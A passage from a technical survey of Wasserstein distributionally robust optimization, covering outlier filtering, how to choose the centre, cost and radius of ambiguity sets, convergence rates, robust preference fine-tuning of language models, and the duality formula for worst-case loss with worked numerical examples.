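The methods above build outlier protection into one estimator or training problem. *Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) instead removes suspicious records before any analysis. Given a share ε of records to discard, it keeps the subset whose empirical distribution is farthest in W_1 from that of the full sample.

Suppose the readings are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100, and one must be discarded. Dropping the 100 leaves a set at distance 19.7 from the full sample, while dropping any other reading gives at most 5.3. The full sample is a mixture of the kept and discarded points, so by the identity of Chen and Paschalidis, the distance from the kept points to the full sample is ε times the distance from the kept points to the discarded points. The method therefore discards the group furthest from the rest of the data, even if that group consists of genuine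 patients with a rare condition.

Xu and colleagues rule such cases out by assumption. They call an outlier far if it is further than the resilience radius (τ above, for a deletion of ε) from every possible clean value, and near otherwise. Near outliers must each have a clean counterpart within that radius, and they do little damage even if they stay. Xu and colleagues also assume that every kept set containing a far outlier scores lower than some kept set containing none, which comes close to assuming that the method works. In their example, the clean data fill a d-dimensional cube of side 1, and their proof for a sample of n points requires the far outliers to lie at a distance of order n√d. For 1,000 points in four dimensions, that is on the order of 2,000 times the side of the cube.

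Under these assumptions, the W_1 error is at most a constant times the resilience radius plus the sampling error of an empirical distribution. For clean distributions with variance at most σ² in every direction, the radius is of order σ√(dε). This is provably optimal when d is at most of order 1/ε.

The theorem concerns the best possible choice of points, which is NP-hard to find. Two of the algorithms, SinkWF and SlicedWF, give each point a weight and adjust the weights by gradient ascent to increase the distance. SinkWF uses the Sinkhorn algorithm, whose unloading prices show how the distance changes with each weight. SlicedWF uses the sliced Wasserstein distance, which takes less memory. The convergence theorem guarantees only that the gradient becomes small, so the weights may settle at a local maximum.

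The filter does best when outliers form a cluster that is not at the edge of the data. In one test, Xu and colleagues drew 500 points from two concentric circles and placed 15% outliers in the gap between them. They measured AUC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random clean point, so 0.5 is chance. SinkWF reached 0.99. COPOD, which flags extreme values in each coordinate, reached 0.48. Deep Isolation Forest, which flags points that random splits separate quickly, reached only 0.05 because it flagged the outer circle instead.

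On 14 standard tabular datasets, the results were mixed. "Variance filter" in the table is the earlier filtering method of Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee.

| Method | Mean AUC, 14 datasets | "yeast" (34% outliers) | "smtp" (0.03% outliers) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Isolation Forest | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| COPOD | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| SlicedWF | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| SinkWF | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
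| Variance filter | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

These averages don't support Xu and colleagues' claim of consistent superiority over existing methods. SinkWF does well when outliers are common. When they are very rare, as in "smtp", discarding them barely changes the distribution, and ordinary variation among the clean points hides the effect.

They also trained an image generator on 70,000 handwritten digits after masking part of some images. The table gives the Fréchet Inception Distance of the generated images, where lower is better.

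| Training data | No masking | Quarter masked, 5% of images | Quarter masked, 15% | Top half masked, 5% | Top half masked, 15% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 12.45 | 17.23 | 21.13 | 12.13 | 14.85 |
| After SlicedWF | 11.25 and 13.27 | 20.77 | 4.83 | 20.77 | 4.83 |
| After SinkWF | 10.13 and 16.15 | 16.17 | 4.83 | 8.98 | 5.04 |

Filtering helped greatly with 15% masked images, but the scores are hard to interpret. With 5% masked images, SlicedWF separated masked from clean images perfectly (AUC 1.00), yet the generator trained on the filtered data did worse than the one trained without filtering. With 15% masked, the filtered data gave much better scores than the 70,000 unmasked images, even though filtered data can't be cleaner than unmasked data. When no image was masked, the paper lists two scores for each filter, and for SinkWF they differ by 6 points. Some of the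 differences in the table probably come from variation between training runs, but the paper reports no repeated runs to measure it.

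## Building an ambiguity set: centre, cost and radius

Whether analysts filter the data first or build protection into training, they must decide which distributions the model should withstand. For a Wasserstein ball, this means choosing a centre, a ground cost and a radius.

### From the clean distribution to the observed data

The minimax theorems for means, densities and regressions centre the ambiguity set on the clean distribution P. This works even though P is unknown, because the estimator never computes anything from the set. Training a model to minimise its worst-case loss does require computing over the set, so the learner centres it on the observed data instead.

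Let P′ be the perturbed distribution and P̂ the empirical distribution of n draws from it. By the triangle inequality,

W_r(P̂, P) ≤ W_r(P̂, P′) + W_r(P′, P) ≤ sampling error + ρ.

A ball around the data with this radius contains P, so a model's worst-case loss over the ball is at least its clean loss.

Sampling error matters even when nobody has perturbed the data. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) motivate the ball with the "optimizer's curse", which is that a sample tends to underestimate the loss of the model that does best on it. Suppose two models both have a true average loss of 1, and their average losses on the sample are independent and normally distributed around 1 with standard deviation 0.1. The lower of the two sample losses is then 0.94 on average, and with ten such models the lowest is 0.85 on average.

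An analyst who knows that the data are normal can centre the ball on a normal distribution with fitted mean and covariance matrix instead of on the empirical distribution. With d = 10, independent coordinates of variance 1 and n = 10,000, the fitted distribution lies about 0.06 from the true one in W_2. If the data are not normal, this centre has an error that more data will not remove. Without knowledge of the distribution's form, Kuhn and colleagues note, the empirical distribution is essentially the best discrete choice. If P has a density, even the best n-point distribution, chosen with full knowledge of P, is at a W_1 distance of order n^(−1/d) from P, and the empirical distribution matches this order.

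The ball can also describe a shift after training, as in the work of Li and colleagues on corrupted training data. Lee and Raginsky study such a shift with clean training data in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances* (2017). The target is then the worst-case loss over the ball around P, which they estimate by the worst-case loss over the ball of the same radius around P̂.

In their example, the training data are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses between two models. One has a loss of 1 everywhere, and the other has a loss of 0 below 1 and a large loss, say 1,000, at 1 and above. Ordinary training always picks the second model, because it has zero loss on every training point. But a drift of 0.00001 in W_1 can move the top 0.45% of the mass to 1, which raises the second model's loss to about 4.5.

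This danger shows up in the ball around the data only if some training point lies close enough to 1. With r = 1, n = 100 and a radius of 0.00001, the largest observation must exceed 0.99, which happens with probability 63%. With a radius of 0.0001 it must exceed 0.9, which is practically certain.

### How fast the empirical distribution converges

The standard bound on the sampling error comes from Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the Rate of Convergence in Wasserstein Distance of the Empirical Measure*. As *Causal Partial Identification via Conditional Optimal Transport* (2025) restates it, the bound needs a finite moment E‖X‖ᵏ for some k > r. For r < d/2 and k ≠ d/(d − r), it is

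E[W_r(P̂, P)ʳ] ≤ C × (E‖X‖ᵏ)^(r/k) × ( n^(−r/d) + n^(−(k−r)/k) ),

where P is the distribution that the data come from and C depends only on r, d and k. If r > d/2, the term n^(−r/d) becomes n^(−1/2), and at r = d/2 there is an extra logarithm. When k is large enough, the first term dominates and W_r is of order n^(−1/d). For d = 10, k has to exceed 10/9 when r = 1 and 2.5 when r = 2.

| n | n^(−1/2), the error of an ordinary average | n^(−1/10), the W_r error for d = 10 |
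| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.25 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.10 |

Halving the error takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as much data. If the perturbation has size 0.1, n is 10,000 and the constants are 1, the ball needs a radius of 0.5, of which 0.4 covers sampling error. For a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, the worst case can exceed the sample average by up to 0.5, although that average is accurate to about 0.01.

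High confidence adds little to the radius. Hsieh and Gan (2025), in *Is Noisy Data a Blessing in Disguise?*, state a version for r = 1 that holds with probability 1 − δ. For d ≥ 3 and large n, the radius is (log(c₁/δ)/(c₂n))^(1/d), where c₁ and c₂ depend on d and on the tails of the data, which must be light. With d = 10 and c₁ of at least 1, going from 95% to 99.9% confidence enlarges the radius by at most 9%. The practical obstacle is the constants, since an analyst can't compute the radius without them. *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* gives bounds with explicit constants.

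The rate n^(−1/d) can be too pessimistic for a given sample size. Weed and Bach's *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* proves that the convergence rate for a single distribution can change radically as n grows. Suppose ten-dimensional data form two equally likely clusters, 1 unit apart and each about 0.001 wide. At first, almost all of the error comes from having too many points in one cluster, and it falls like 0.4/√n. The error inside the clusters falls more slowly, like n^(−1/10), and becomes the larger part only after roughly three million observations.

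### Smaller radii for a given task

The radius only needs to be large enough that every model's worst-case loss over the ball is at least its clean loss, which can hold even if the ball does not contain P. Losses of the form ⟨v, x⟩, where v is any vector of length 1, are an example. Their worst-case value over a ball of radius ρ around the data is the sample average plus ρ, because the adversary shifts every point by ρ in the direction v. This is at least the true average for every v exactly when the sample mean lies within ρ of the true mean. For ten independent coordinates with variance 1 and n = 10,000, a radius of 0.043 is enough with probability 95%, whereas a ball that contains P needs a radius of about 0.4.

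Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy generalised this idea with their profile function. For each candidate parameter value, the function gives the lowest transport cost from P̂ to a distribution for which that value would be optimal. The analyst sets the radius to the 95% quantile of the function's value at the true parameter. As the sample grows, the probability that the ball contains a distribution for which the true parameter is optimal tends to 95%. When the parameter is a mean and r = 2, the lowest-cost change shifts every data point by the same amount, so the profile function is the squared distance between the sample mean and the candidate, and the radius is again 0.043. The guarantee is asymptotic and concerns the parameter, so it does not bound the model's loss at a given n.

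Rui Gao's bounds hold at finite n. Their 1/√n rate can be derived simply for a single loss. If outcomes lie at most Δ apart and the loss is L-Lipschitz, its values span at most LΔ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample average falls short of the true average by more than LΔ√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at most δ. If the worst-case average over a W_1 ball of radius ρ is the sample average plus Lρ, a radius of Δ√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) makes it at least the true average with probability at least 1 − δ. This radius is 0.012 for Δ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Gao extends the result to classes of models by relating the sampling error of each loss to how steeply it varies. The proof assumes that P satisfies a transport inequality like Talagrand's, which bounds the Wasserstein distance in terms of the KL divergence, and the resulting bounds include small residual terms.

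*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) removes most of these conditions. If the sample size n is large enough and the radius exceeds a/√n for a constant a, then with probability at least 1 − δ the worst-case loss over the ball is at least the true loss for all models at once. The result requires a closed and bounded set of possible outcomes, a continuous cost, and continuous losses from a family that is not too rich. It covers least squares, support vector machines, k-means and neural networks whose activation functions have kinks.

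Their radius bounds the average cost, not the distance. For squared distance, a cost of order n^(−1/2) corresponds to a W_2 radius of order n^(−1/4). At n = 10,000, ignoring constants, the cost is 0.01 and the W_2 radius is 0.1. The constants are also large. If we set the upper bound on the losses, the richness of the family and the theorem's two problem-specific constants all to 1, and take δ = 0.05, the theorem applies only from about 2.6 million observations, where the cost radius is 0.18.

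One of the problem-specific constants is the critical radius. Each model has an average cost of moving a data point to the nearest point where that model's loss is highest, and the critical radius is the smallest of these averages over all models. At any larger radius, at least one model's worst-case loss equals its maximum loss, so the guarantee is uninformative for that model. The guarantee also assumes that the sample comes from the distribution of interest. If a scanner has already perturbed the data by ρ, the radius has to cover that perturbation as well.

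All of these radii shrink as n grows, which is appropriate when the ball only has to cover sampling error. A radius meant to cover an attack or the shift from a new scanner stays fixed. For a fixed radius, Lee and Raginsky prove that minimising the worst-case loss over the ball around P̂ gives a worst-case loss over the ball around P within order 1/√n of the lowest possible. They assume bounded data and bounded, L-Lipschitz losses. For r > 1, one of their error terms contains the factor 1/ρ^(r−1), so the bound is loose when ρ is small.

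Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, remove this factor. Their bound does not depend on the radius, and it covers transport costs that are zero up to some distance and positive beyond it. The losses must lie between 0 and a fixed maximum and be Lipschitz in the features, and the cost must forbid label changes. If the maximum loss is 1 and n is 10,000, then with probability at least 98.9% the trained model's worst-case loss is within 0.03 plus a complexity term of the lowest possible. The complexity term shrinks like 1/√n for model classes that are not too rich. The bound takes ρ as given, so it doesn't help with choosing the radius.

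Many analysts choose the radius by cross-validation. They set aside part of the data, train a model for each candidate radius on the rest, and keep the radius whose model does best on the held-out part. For a single split with losses between 0 and 1, ten candidate radii and 1,000 held-out points, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that the average held-out losses of all ten models lie within 0.055 of their expected losses with probability at least 95%. These are expected losses under the distribution that the held-out points come from. If every image comes from hospital A, cross-validation can find a radius that suits the sampling error, but it can't show how far hospital B's scanner differs.

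An analyst who uses the same data for many decisions may still want a set that contains P. Papagoudis and Boskos (2026), in *Local-Discrepancy Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, try to exclude implausible distributions from such a set by dividing the space into regions, each with its own transport budget. Suppose readings are uniform between 0 and 10 and the total W_1 budget is 0.1. In an ordinary ball, the adversary can use the whole budget on the tenth of the readings above 9 and move them by 1 on average. With ten regions and a budget of 0.01 each, the adversary can move those readings by at most 0.1 on average. Sampling error tends to spread evenly over uniform data, so the distributions that the local set excludes are mostly implausible. Papagoudis and Boskos calibrate the budgets numerically so that the set contains the true distribution at a chosen rate over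 a class of distributions. In their simulations, local sets can give better decisions than ordinary balls, but the method has no finite-sample theorem yet.

### When the noise mechanism is known

Sometimes the analyst knows exactly how the data became noisy, for instance when a hospital added random noise to protect patients' privacy. Hsieh and Gan use this knowledge by including a candidate clean distribution in the set if, after adding the known noise, it lies within the radius of the observed data. The radius then has to cover only the sampling error, and the formula above gives its value. Enlarging the ball by the size of the noise would also be safe, but it would ignore what the analyst knows about the noise. For bounded data, r = 1 and the ℓ_1 norm, the set contains the clean distribution with probability 1 − δ. An analyst who maximises worst-case expected utility over the set therefore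 gets at least the calculated worst-case value with the same probability.

If the noise has mean zero and the utility is concave, the worst-case expected utility over the set is also at least as high as over an ordinary ball of the same radius around the noisy data. The noisy version of every distribution in the set lies in that ball, provided the ball allows values outside the clean range. Adding mean-zero noise cannot raise the expectation of a concave function, so each clean distribution has at least the expected utility of its noisy version, which is at least the worst case over the ball. If the noise has a small bias, the worst case over the set can be lower than the worst case over the ball, by up to the size of the bias times the rate at which worst-case utility falls with the radius.

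Hsieh and Gan's convex programme for computing the answer does not match this set. It uses the average distance between an observation and all possible noisy versions of a clean point, as if the noise in the observation were unrelated to the noise in the point. Suppose the clean reading is always 0, the noise is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and half of the observations are 1 and half −1. The noisy version of the clean distribution then matches the data exactly, so its distance from them is 0, but the average distance in the programme is 1. For any radius below 1, no clean distribution satisfies the programme's constraint.

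No algorithm can fully remove the effect of noise, because adding the same noise to two distributions can shrink the distance between them, as in the earlier example with normal data, and sometimes almost to nothing. For example, a reading that is always 0 and one that is 0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability are 0.1 apart in W_1. After adding noise with standard deviation 1 to both, they are only about 0.004 apart.

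### What the ground cost allows

The radius limits the total spending, and the ground cost sets the prices. For labelled data, a common choice is

c((x, y), (x′, y′)) = ‖x − x′‖ʳ + κ × 1{y ≠ y′},

where the last factor is 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise. With r = 1 and a radius of 0.1, the adversary can flip up to 10% of the labels if κ = 1, and up to 1% if κ = 10. An infinite κ forbids flips altogether. The same device works for features. If a hospital records ages exactly and blood pressure badly, an infinite price on changing age leaves only distributions in which the blood pressures have moved.

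The adversary uses the budget where the loss rises fastest per unit of cost. Take the hinge loss of a support vector machine, max(0, 1 − y f(x)), for a predictor f with values between −5 and 5 and slope 1. Moving the features by one unit raises the loss by at most 1, while flipping a label, at cost κ, can raise it from 0 to 6. The worst case therefore consists mostly of wrong labels when κ is below 6, at least when the model is very confident, and mostly of altered features when κ is above 6. Setting κ = 1, which can look neutral, in effect trains the model against mislabelling.

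### A ball over preference gaps

Two methods for fine-tuning language models show how much the choice of transport cost matters. Both build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on prompts that each have two responses and a label marking the one people preferred. A response's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model being trained to its probability under a fixed reference model. The gap m is a constant times the difference between the preferred response's score and the other's. DPO minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), which rewards large positive gaps.

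*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces SGPO, a framework that puts a W_1 ball of radius ρ around the empirical distribution of the gaps. Because each gap is a single number, high dimension does not worsen the sampling error. But Chu and colleagues state in a lemma that, with this cost, the worst-case loss equals the DPO loss plus ρ if the adversary may move gaps anywhere on the line. The adversary approaches this value by moving a tiny share ρ/t of the gaps down by a very large amount t, where the loss rises by almost 1 per unit. The added ρ is the same for every model, so training picks the same model as DPO whatever the radius.

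Chu and colleagues avoid this by restricting the gaps to a window around the observed values. They approximate the loss by six straight lines, solve a convex programme for the worst-case gaps, and use the resulting weights in training. Any benefit of the ball must therefore come from the window, the approximation and the weights. Their regret theorems do not support a benefit. Regret is how much better the best model would do on a given gap distribution than the one being evaluated, but as written, performance depends only on that distribution, not on the model. Every model then has zero regret, so the stated advantage over DPO cannot hold.

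The experiments started with 2,000 human-labelled pairs from a dataset of 60,000. In three rounds, the model wrote responses to 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 further prompts, ranked them itself, and trained on the results with the robust weights. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's, here corrected for length. SPA is an earlier method that also lets the model rank its own responses.

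| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO on the 2,000 pairs | 9.03% | 20.61% |
| SPA | 15.39% | 21.85% |
| SGPO | 24.44% | 33.33% |

The gains are large, but the ball accounts for less than half of them. Mistral 7B already reached 19.76% with a radius of 0. Performance was best at a radius of 0.01, was 23.20% at 0.05, and fell again at 0.1. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversation out of 10, SGPO with Mistral scored 6.68, slightly below plain DPO's 6.81.

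Other results suggest that differences of a few points in win rate mean little. When Chu and colleagues flipped a quarter of the 2,000 labels, Mistral's win rate fell from 26.90% to 19.70%, but Llama's rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They attribute the rise to the noise acting as a regularizer. However, the rise is larger than any effect of the radius, so it may equally reflect variation between training runs.

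### Separate balls for groups, prompts and labels

In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) give each kind of change its own ball and cost. The training data fall into groups, such as different populations of users.

- Between groups there is no natural distance, so moving mass from any group to any other costs 1. The Wasserstein distance between group shares is then the total variation distance.
- Within a group, the adversary may move the embedding of a prompt (the vector that represents it inside the model) at a cost of half the squared distance. Changing the responses costs infinitely much.
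- For each prompt and pair of responses, flipping the preference label costs 1, so a radius of 0.05 allows a flip with probability 5%.

As an example of the group ball, suppose three groups make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the data and have average losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, so the overall average is 0.40. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary moves 10% of the mass from the easiest group to the hardest, and the average loss rises to 0.47.

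The label ball also has a simple solution. Flipping a label turns the gap m into −m, which raises the DPO loss by exactly m. The adversary therefore flips labels only where m is positive, and the worst-case loss with label radius ρ is

log(1 + e^(−m)) + ρ × max(m, 0).

Unlike SGPO's added constant, this penalty depends on the model, and it stops the gaps from growing without limit. For ρ below one half, the best gap is log((1 − ρ)/ρ). At ρ = 0.05 this is 2.94, which means the model gives the preferred response a 95% chance of being the better one. The two methods use the same loss but different transport costs. In SGPO, the cost of reversing a gap is twice the gap's size, while in TPO it is the same for every gap.

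For the prompts, Jian and Yang's algorithm uses gradient ascent to search for a harmful change to each embedding. It caps every change at √(2ρ), where ρ is now the prompt radius, although the ball limits only the average transport cost. Training therefore leaves out distributions in the stated set that move a few prompts further than the cap. Jian and Yang prove that the fitted parameters converge to the best ones for the robust objective at rate n^(−1/4), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the size of the smallest group. They assume that the logarithms of response probabilities are linear in the parameters, up to normalisation, which does not hold for the networks in their experiments.

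They tested the method on a preference dataset built from short texts labelled by emotion. They clustered the data into six groups, then changed the group shares in the test data, replaced words in its prompts with synonyms, changed the reward that generates its preferences, or did all three. The table gives the percentage of correct preferences in the worst group for Qwen2.5 0.5B. WDPO is an earlier method with one Wasserstein ball over the whole preference distribution.

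| Method | No shift | Group shift | Prompt shift | Preference shift | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 77.78 | 76.15 | 76.98 | 78.16 | 76.40 |
| WDPO | 84.13 | 78.90 | 82.20 | 81.46 | 78.76 |
| TPO, group ball only | 77.27 | 76.76 | 78.28 | 79.24 | 76.11 |
| TPO, label ball only | 78.28 | 77.98 | 79.75 | 79.99 | 76.11 |
| TPO, prompt ball only | 83.77 | 80.43 | 81.05 | 83.03 | 79.65 |
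| TPO, all balls | 85.12 | 81.65 | 82.56 | 82.34 | 79.94 |

TPO with all three balls is best in four of the five columns. The results for individual balls do not fit the idea that each one protects against its own kind of shift. The prompt ball alone beats the group ball by almost four points under a group shift, and beats the label ball by three under a preference shift. Most of the benefit seems to come from perturbing the embeddings, whatever the shift at test time. A single joint ball is not reliable either. WDPO, which uses one, had lower average accuracy than plain DPO on Llama 3.2 1B in all five settings.

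The label ball does have some effect when an attacker flips labels in the training data. TPO did best at high poisoning rates when the attacker flipped the pairs with the largest gaps, as expected from the penalty on large gaps. rDPO, a method designed for random label noise, did best when the flips were random.

### Moving outcomes or changing their weights

TPO's group ball only changes weights, and divergence-based sets do the same across the whole dataset. Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory*, describe divergence-based sets as covering errors in likelihoods and transport-based sets as covering errors in outcomes. In Lee and Raginsky's example, every observed loss of the fragile model is 0. A Kullback–Leibler ball can only reweight the data, so the model's worst-case loss stays at 0 for any radius and the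 learner always picks it.

Some other divergences, including total variation and the KL divergence with its arguments swapped, allow mass away from the data points. Their value does not depend on where the new mass lands, so the adversary places it at the worst point in the whole space, however implausible.

A Wasserstein ball is less suitable than a KL ball when the weights change. Suppose a rare type of tissue makes up 10% of hospital A's images and 30% of hospital B's, and its images lie 10 units from the others. The KL divergence of B's mix from A's is only 0.15. The W_1 distance is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and a ball of radius 2 also contains every distribution obtained by moving all of A's images by 2 units. A model that withstands all of these may be far too cautious, because it protects against changes that never occur.

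Blanchet and colleagues propose an ambiguity set in which the adversary can change outcomes, their weights or both. They pair each outcome with a weight and apply optimal transport to the pairs, with a joint cost for moving the outcome and the weight. The weights must average 1. Depending on the cost and the constraint on the weights, this gives Wasserstein sets, divergence sets or sets based on the entropy-penalised transport of the Sinkhorn algorithm.

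Birrell and Shen study a two-step version, in which the adversary first reweights the distribution and then moves the points. The divergence from the first step plus the transport cost of the second must not exceed the radius. In the tissue example, if the transport cost is the distance, raising the rare type to 30% adds 0.15 and then shifting every image by 0.1 adds 0.1, for a total of 0.25. The units of the data matter again in this sum, because rescaling the images changes the transport cost relative to the divergence.

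For classification, Birrell and Shen prove that the lowest worst-case loss over such a set around the data converges to its counterpart for a set around P. The chance of failure includes a term for each class, and this term is large when the class is rare. If the rarest class makes up 1% of the data, its term alone stays above 5% until n reaches about 15,000.

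## Computing the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball

Once the centre, ground cost and radius are fixed, the analyst has to find, for every candidate model, the largest expected loss that any distribution in the ball can produce. Kuhn and colleagues describe the whole task as a zero-sum game, in which the analyst picks a model and an adversary then picks the distribution. The adversary's problem is

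maximise E ℓ(Z) over all distributions Q of Z with W_r(P̂, Q) ≤ ρ,

where ℓ(z) is the model's loss on a data point z, and P̂ is the empirical distribution of the observed points z₁, …, z_n. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, but duality reduces the problem to a search over one number λ and a separate search for each data point.

### A price on transport

Suppose the adversary has no budget but pays a price λ for each unit of transport cost. The data points then no longer compete for a shared budget, so the adversary can treat each one separately and send z_i to the point z with the best trade-off between higher loss and distance moved. Call the value of this trade-off the score of z_i:

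score_λ(z_i) = sup over z of { ℓ(z) − λ‖z − z_i‖ʳ }.

Strong duality states that, for every ρ > 0,

worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρʳ + average of score_λ(z_i) }.

The right side is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Take any Q in the ball and an optimal coupling of P̂ with Q. The loss at the endpoint Z of each move is at most the score of the starting point plus λ times the transport cost of the move. The average transport cost is at most ρʳ, so averaging over the coupling gives E ℓ(Z) ≤ λρʳ + average score for every λ ≥ 0.

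Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show that the two sides are equal by studying the worst-case loss as a function V(b) of the budget b = ρʳ. This function is concave, because an equal mixture of two distributions has the average of their expected losses and at most the average of their transport costs. A concave function lies on or below its tangent, so if the tangent at b has slope λ, then V(b) − λb is the largest value of V(b′) − λb′ over all budgets b′. This maximum equals the largest value, over all distributions, of the expected loss minus λ times the transport cost, which is the average score. Hence V(b) = λb + average score.

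The proof allows any transport cost and any measurable loss whose average over the data is not −∞, provided the adversary's best response can be worked out point by point, which holds for Wasserstein balls. Earlier proofs by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn and by Zhao and Guan required the ball to be centred on an empirical distribution and the space of outcomes to be convex. Gao and Kleywegt (2016) dropped both requirements in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*.

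The optimal λ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) equates the slope at a budget of zero, called the worst-case sensitivity, with the smallest optimal λ at that budget.

The dual formula can differ from the worst-case loss when the radius is exactly zero. In an example from Zhang, Yang and Gao, every observed reading is 0, and the loss is 0 for a reading of 0 and 1 for any other reading. The worst-case loss is 1 at every positive radius but 0 at radius zero, where the dual formula still gives 1.

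### Squared loss, step by step

Let the data be numbers with average square 1, let ℓ(z) = z², and take r = 2. For a data point x and a price λ above 1, the function z² − λ(z − x)² has its peak at

z = λx/(λ − 1), where it equals λx²/(λ − 1).

For λ below 1 the function has no upper limit, and for λ = 1 it has none unless x = 0. The average of x² is 1, so the dual problem is to minimise

λρ² + λ/(λ − 1)

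over λ > 1. The derivative, ρ² − 1/(λ − 1)², is zero at λ = 1 + 1/ρ, and the minimum is

(1 + ρ)².

At this value of the multiplier, the adversary stretches every reading x to (1 + ρ)x. The average squared move is ρ², the most the ball allows. For ρ = 0.1 the multiplier is 11 and the worst-case loss is 1.21. If the readings have mean zero, shifting all of them by 0.1 has the same average squared move but gives a loss of only 1.01. Stretching raises the loss more because it moves the large readings furthest, and their squares grow fastest.

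Under W_1, the score is the supremum over z of z² − λ|z − x|. This is infinite for every λ, so the worst-case loss is infinite for every positive radius. As in the earlier discussion of second moments, the adversary can move a shrinking share of the mass farther and farther away.

### How fast the loss may grow

Whether the worst case is finite depends on how the loss grows far from the data. Gao and Kleywegt define the growth rate γ as the limiting ratio of ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) to ‖z − z₀‖ʳ as z moves away from a fixed point z₀. If γ is infinite, so is the worst-case loss, for every ρ > 0. If γ is finite and the loss is upper semicontinuous (it may jump up at a point but not drop there), the worst-case loss is finite and duality holds. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning language models, restates the condition without a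 limit: there are constants L and M such that

ℓ(z) − ℓ(z₀) ≤ L‖z − z₀‖ʳ + M for all z.

Squared error therefore needs r ≥ 2, while absolute error, the hinge loss and the logistic loss need only r ≥ 1.

On a bounded set of outcomes, a loss that is bounded above always meets the condition, but the worst case can still be very large. Suppose every reading is 0 and the instrument cannot show more than 300. With r = 1 and ρ = 1, the adversary moves one reading in 300 from 0 to 300, and the worst-case second moment is 300.

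The worst-case loss can be finite even if no distribution attains it. Gao and Kleywegt give an example with all the data at 0, non-negative outcomes, r = 1 and the loss max(0, z − a) for some a > 0. Moving a share s of the mass to ρ/s gives an expected loss of ρ − sa, which approaches ρ as s shrinks but never equals it. On ℝᵈ, a worst-case distribution exists whenever the optimal dual multiplier λ is greater than γ. In this example, λ = γ = 1.

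### The worst-case distribution and its coupling

When a worst-case distribution exists, we can build one from the dual solution by moving each z_i to a point that attains its score at the optimal λ. If λ is positive, the total transport cost is exactly ρʳ, and pairing each data point with its destination is an optimal coupling. By weak duality, a coupling with a lower cost c would limit the expected loss to λc + average score, but the distribution's expected loss is λρʳ + average score, which is higher.

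A data point can have several destinations with the same score, and the adversary may have to split the point's mass among them to use up the budget. Gao and Kleywegt prove that splitting one data point in two is enough, so some worst-case distribution has at most n + 1 points.

Suppose a classifier labels five images correctly, and their distances to the nearest misclassified input are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 1. The loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, r is 1 and ρ is 0.1, so the adversary may move the five images by 0.5 in total. It moves the nearest images first, using 0.1 for the first and 0.2 for the second. The remaining 0.2 is enough to move half of the third image's probability mass, so the worst-case error rate is 2.5/5 = 50%. Because the third image's mass is split, staying and moving have the same score for it, so 1 − 0.4λ = 0 and λ = 2.5. The dual formula then gives the same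 error rate, 0.25 + (0.75 + 0.5)/5 = 0.5.

With r = 2 and the same ρ, the average squared move may be at most 0.01, which is enough to misclassify the first two images and gives an error rate of 40%. With r = ∞, no image may move farther than ρ, so only the first can be misclassified and the error rate is 20%.

The order r matters as much for trained networks. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, searched for distributions that lower accuracy around the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. One network classified 84.59% of the unaltered images correctly. With ρ = 8/255 in the ℓ_∞ norm and no label changes, the worst distributions they found reduced its accuracy to 12.89% for r = 1, 25.19% for r = 2 and 55.54% for r = ∞. These figures are upper bounds on the true worst-case accuracies.

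The score is the hard part to compute because it requires a global maximum over z. If the loss is concave in z and the outcomes form a convex set, the analyst can restrict the search to one destination per data point and solve a convex problem. For r = 1, a loss that is the maximum of several concave functions also leads to a convex programme. The loss of a neural network has neither form, so training one against the worst-case loss relies on approximations.

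### When the ball becomes a penalty

For some losses the dual has a closed form, and robust training becomes ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the coefficients. This penalty is a form of regularization, a long-standing way to reduce overfitting.

The simplest case is a linear loss ⟨w, z⟩. Moving a point by a distance t raises the loss by at most t‖w‖_*, where the dual norm ‖w‖_* is the largest value of ⟨w, v⟩ over all vectors v of length 1. The adversary does best by moving every point by ρ in that direction, so for every order r

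worst-case loss = average loss + ρ‖w‖_*.

For w = (3, −4), the dual norm is 5 if the ground cost uses the Euclidean norm, 7 if it uses the ℓ_∞ norm and 4 if it uses the ℓ_1 norm. The ℓ_∞ norm lets the adversary change every coordinate at once and gives the ℓ_1 penalty of the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to zero.

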